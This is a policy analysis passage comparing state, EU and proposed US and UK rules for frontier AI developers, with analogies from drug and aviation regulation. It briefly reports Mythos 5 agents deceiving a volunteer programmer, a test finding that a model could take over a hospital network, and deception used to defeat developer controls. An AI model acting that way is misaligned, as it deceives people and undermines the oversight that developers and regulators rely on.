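### State laws: reports and fines, but few orders

American states have also passed laws for frontier developers, which mainly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares them with the EU's rules. The range of 2 to 15 days comes from the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act that most leading developers, but not Meta, have signed.

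| Law | Who receives a report of a serious incident | Deadline | Power to order a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Yes |
| California SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | None in the Act |
| New York RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | None in the Act |

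In California, the duty to report depends on what has already happened. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if the model uses it to defeat its own developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Neither provision clearly covers the July incident in which Mythos 5 agents, operating from the British institute's computers, deceived a volunteer programmer, because they injured nobody and their target was not their developer, Anthropic.

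A worrying test result does not count as an incident under SB 53 either. If CAISI privately told Heron's developer that the model could take over a hospital network, the law would not generally require the company to pass on the warning. Large developers must, however, regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

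That last duty gives some legal force to the kind of promise companies made at Seoul in 2024. The company still writes the framework, but it must follow it. If Heron's developer had promised to delay any model that passed a certain hacking threshold and then released one anyway, California could fine the developer. The state could not set a lower threshold or choose the fix.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 prohibited the release of a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the final law dropped this ban and kept the reporting duties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even a $3 million fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, so publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

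### Proposals in Washington and London

Proposals to change the institutes' position combine two aims. One is to protect an institute from the next minister by fixing its existence, tasks and budget in law. The other is to give the institute, or another agency, power over developers. A statute can achieve the first aim without the second.

The bill to write CAISI into law, which a House committee advanced in June 2026, is mainly meant to make the centre permanent. In 2025 the Commerce Department changed the centre's priorities by announcement, which a statute would have made harder. But a permanent CAISI could still depend on voluntary agreements for access.

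In September 2025 senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before release, and would fine those that did not at least $1 million a day. A compulsory programme outside CAISI could leave developers with little time for voluntary work with CAISI.

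By early December, Congress had not given the government the power to block dangerous models, though three bills that would do so were still under discussion. Any that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly over concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys in a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. That improves the prospects for new bills, though Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

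The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a smaller change that would keep the June executive order. Its complaint is that the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models pass it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The plan has two parts:

1. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres work under government contracts that restrict outside business, so they don't rely on money from developers.
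2. NIST would consult the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA and then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive a model early.

Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation admits that another assessor would add time and cost, but argues that the centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff.

Published criteria would help address the complaint that officials can favour some companies. The assessors would be independent of developers, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them and already funds their work, so they might hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold was wrong. Congress could reduce this problem by having another department choose the assessors or by requiring them to report directly to Congress. The plan would also let developers choose not to submit a model, and the administration does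 not appear to have adopted it.

In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, though the government had no such bill in its programme. Under a single regulator, the AI Security Institute could still test models and pass its findings to the regulator, which would decide whether they justified an order. This arrangement would protect the institute's technical role, but developers would know that anything they showed the institute might reach the regulator.

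### Would binding power make models safer?

The main argument for binding power is that refusing a regulator then has consequences. In the early 2000s, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take a dangerous drug off the market but could not dictate the wording of a new safety warning on one already on sale. It spent more than a year negotiating with Merck over heart attack warnings for its painkiller Vioxx. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, and in 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order changes to safety warnings.

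The Vioxx case also shows the risk of relying on one extreme measure. An agency that can only ban a product will hesitate to act on evidence that justifies a smaller step. The export-control order against Fable 5 had a similar defect, because it stopped the whole service when officials' stated concern was a flaw in its safeguards. The AI Act's range of measures, from asking questions to ordering a recall, is better suited to serious but uncertain findings.

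In AI, the best evidence that legal compulsion produces more information comes from the AI Office's autumn requests. If Euronews is right, OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents that the office found inadequate, and its legal power let it demand more. But the Commission had to ask again in November, so the first answers evidently did not give it a complete picture.

Supporters also argue that binding rules make criteria and appeals public, but that depends on the law that creates the power. The Fable 5 order was binding, but it contained no technical standard and offered no hearing before it took effect. The EU's procedure gives a developer reasons, access to documents and recourse to a court, because the Commission wrote those rights into its rules and EU law requires many of them. A bill that only allowed officials to block models would not give developers the same protection.

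Opponents fear that developers will share less with an agency that can punish them. The export-control order made that fear more plausible. The Commission learned of some incidents from the press, which shows that even a legal duty to report can leave a regulator uninformed. Voluntary arrangements do not guarantee openness either. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute before release, although the institute could not penalise it.

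Aviation has reduced this problem by separating the body that receives reports from the one that punishes. Since 1976 American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power over their licences. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does have that power, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them within 10 days. An AI institute could receive confidential reports from developers in the same way. The arrangement would need exceptions, as it has in aviation for crimes and accidents. Otherwise a company could use a report to escape responsibility for a danger it had knowingly created.

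Compulsory tests can also become a formality. Before the Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017, the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. The aircraft passed, but its flight-control software could push the nose down when a single sensor failed. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The AI Act carries a similar risk because its most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which several research and advocacy groups make this complaint and ask that officials be able to check claims about computing power and test results for themselves.

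The 737 MAX case is also relevant to whether an agency has the skill and confidence to decide. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. Although it had the power to ground the aircraft, it ordered changes to the flight manual and let them keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came in March 2019, more than four months after the first, and the FAA grounded the fleet within days.

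Lack of staff is a difficulty for AI regulators. In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. The Commission has tried to compensate by recruiting outside experts. It also made Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, its lead scientific adviser, according to a copy of its announcement in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Part-time advisers can help judge tests, but regulators still need staff to run them.

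The FDA had a similar shortage until 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees for reviewing their products. The agency hired more reviewers and reached decisions faster, though critics have long worried that the fees make it too eager to please the industry. An AI regulator that relied on fees from four or five large developers would face a greater risk of this.

A government can get some of the benefit of binding power without letting officials choose the fix. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but cannot order them. By law, the Transportation Secretary must respond in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the board sends the department, and give reasons for any refusal. This duty falls on a government department, and AI developers have no equivalent. If they did, Heron's developer could still have rejected the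 advice to delay its launch, but it would have had to put its reasons on record.
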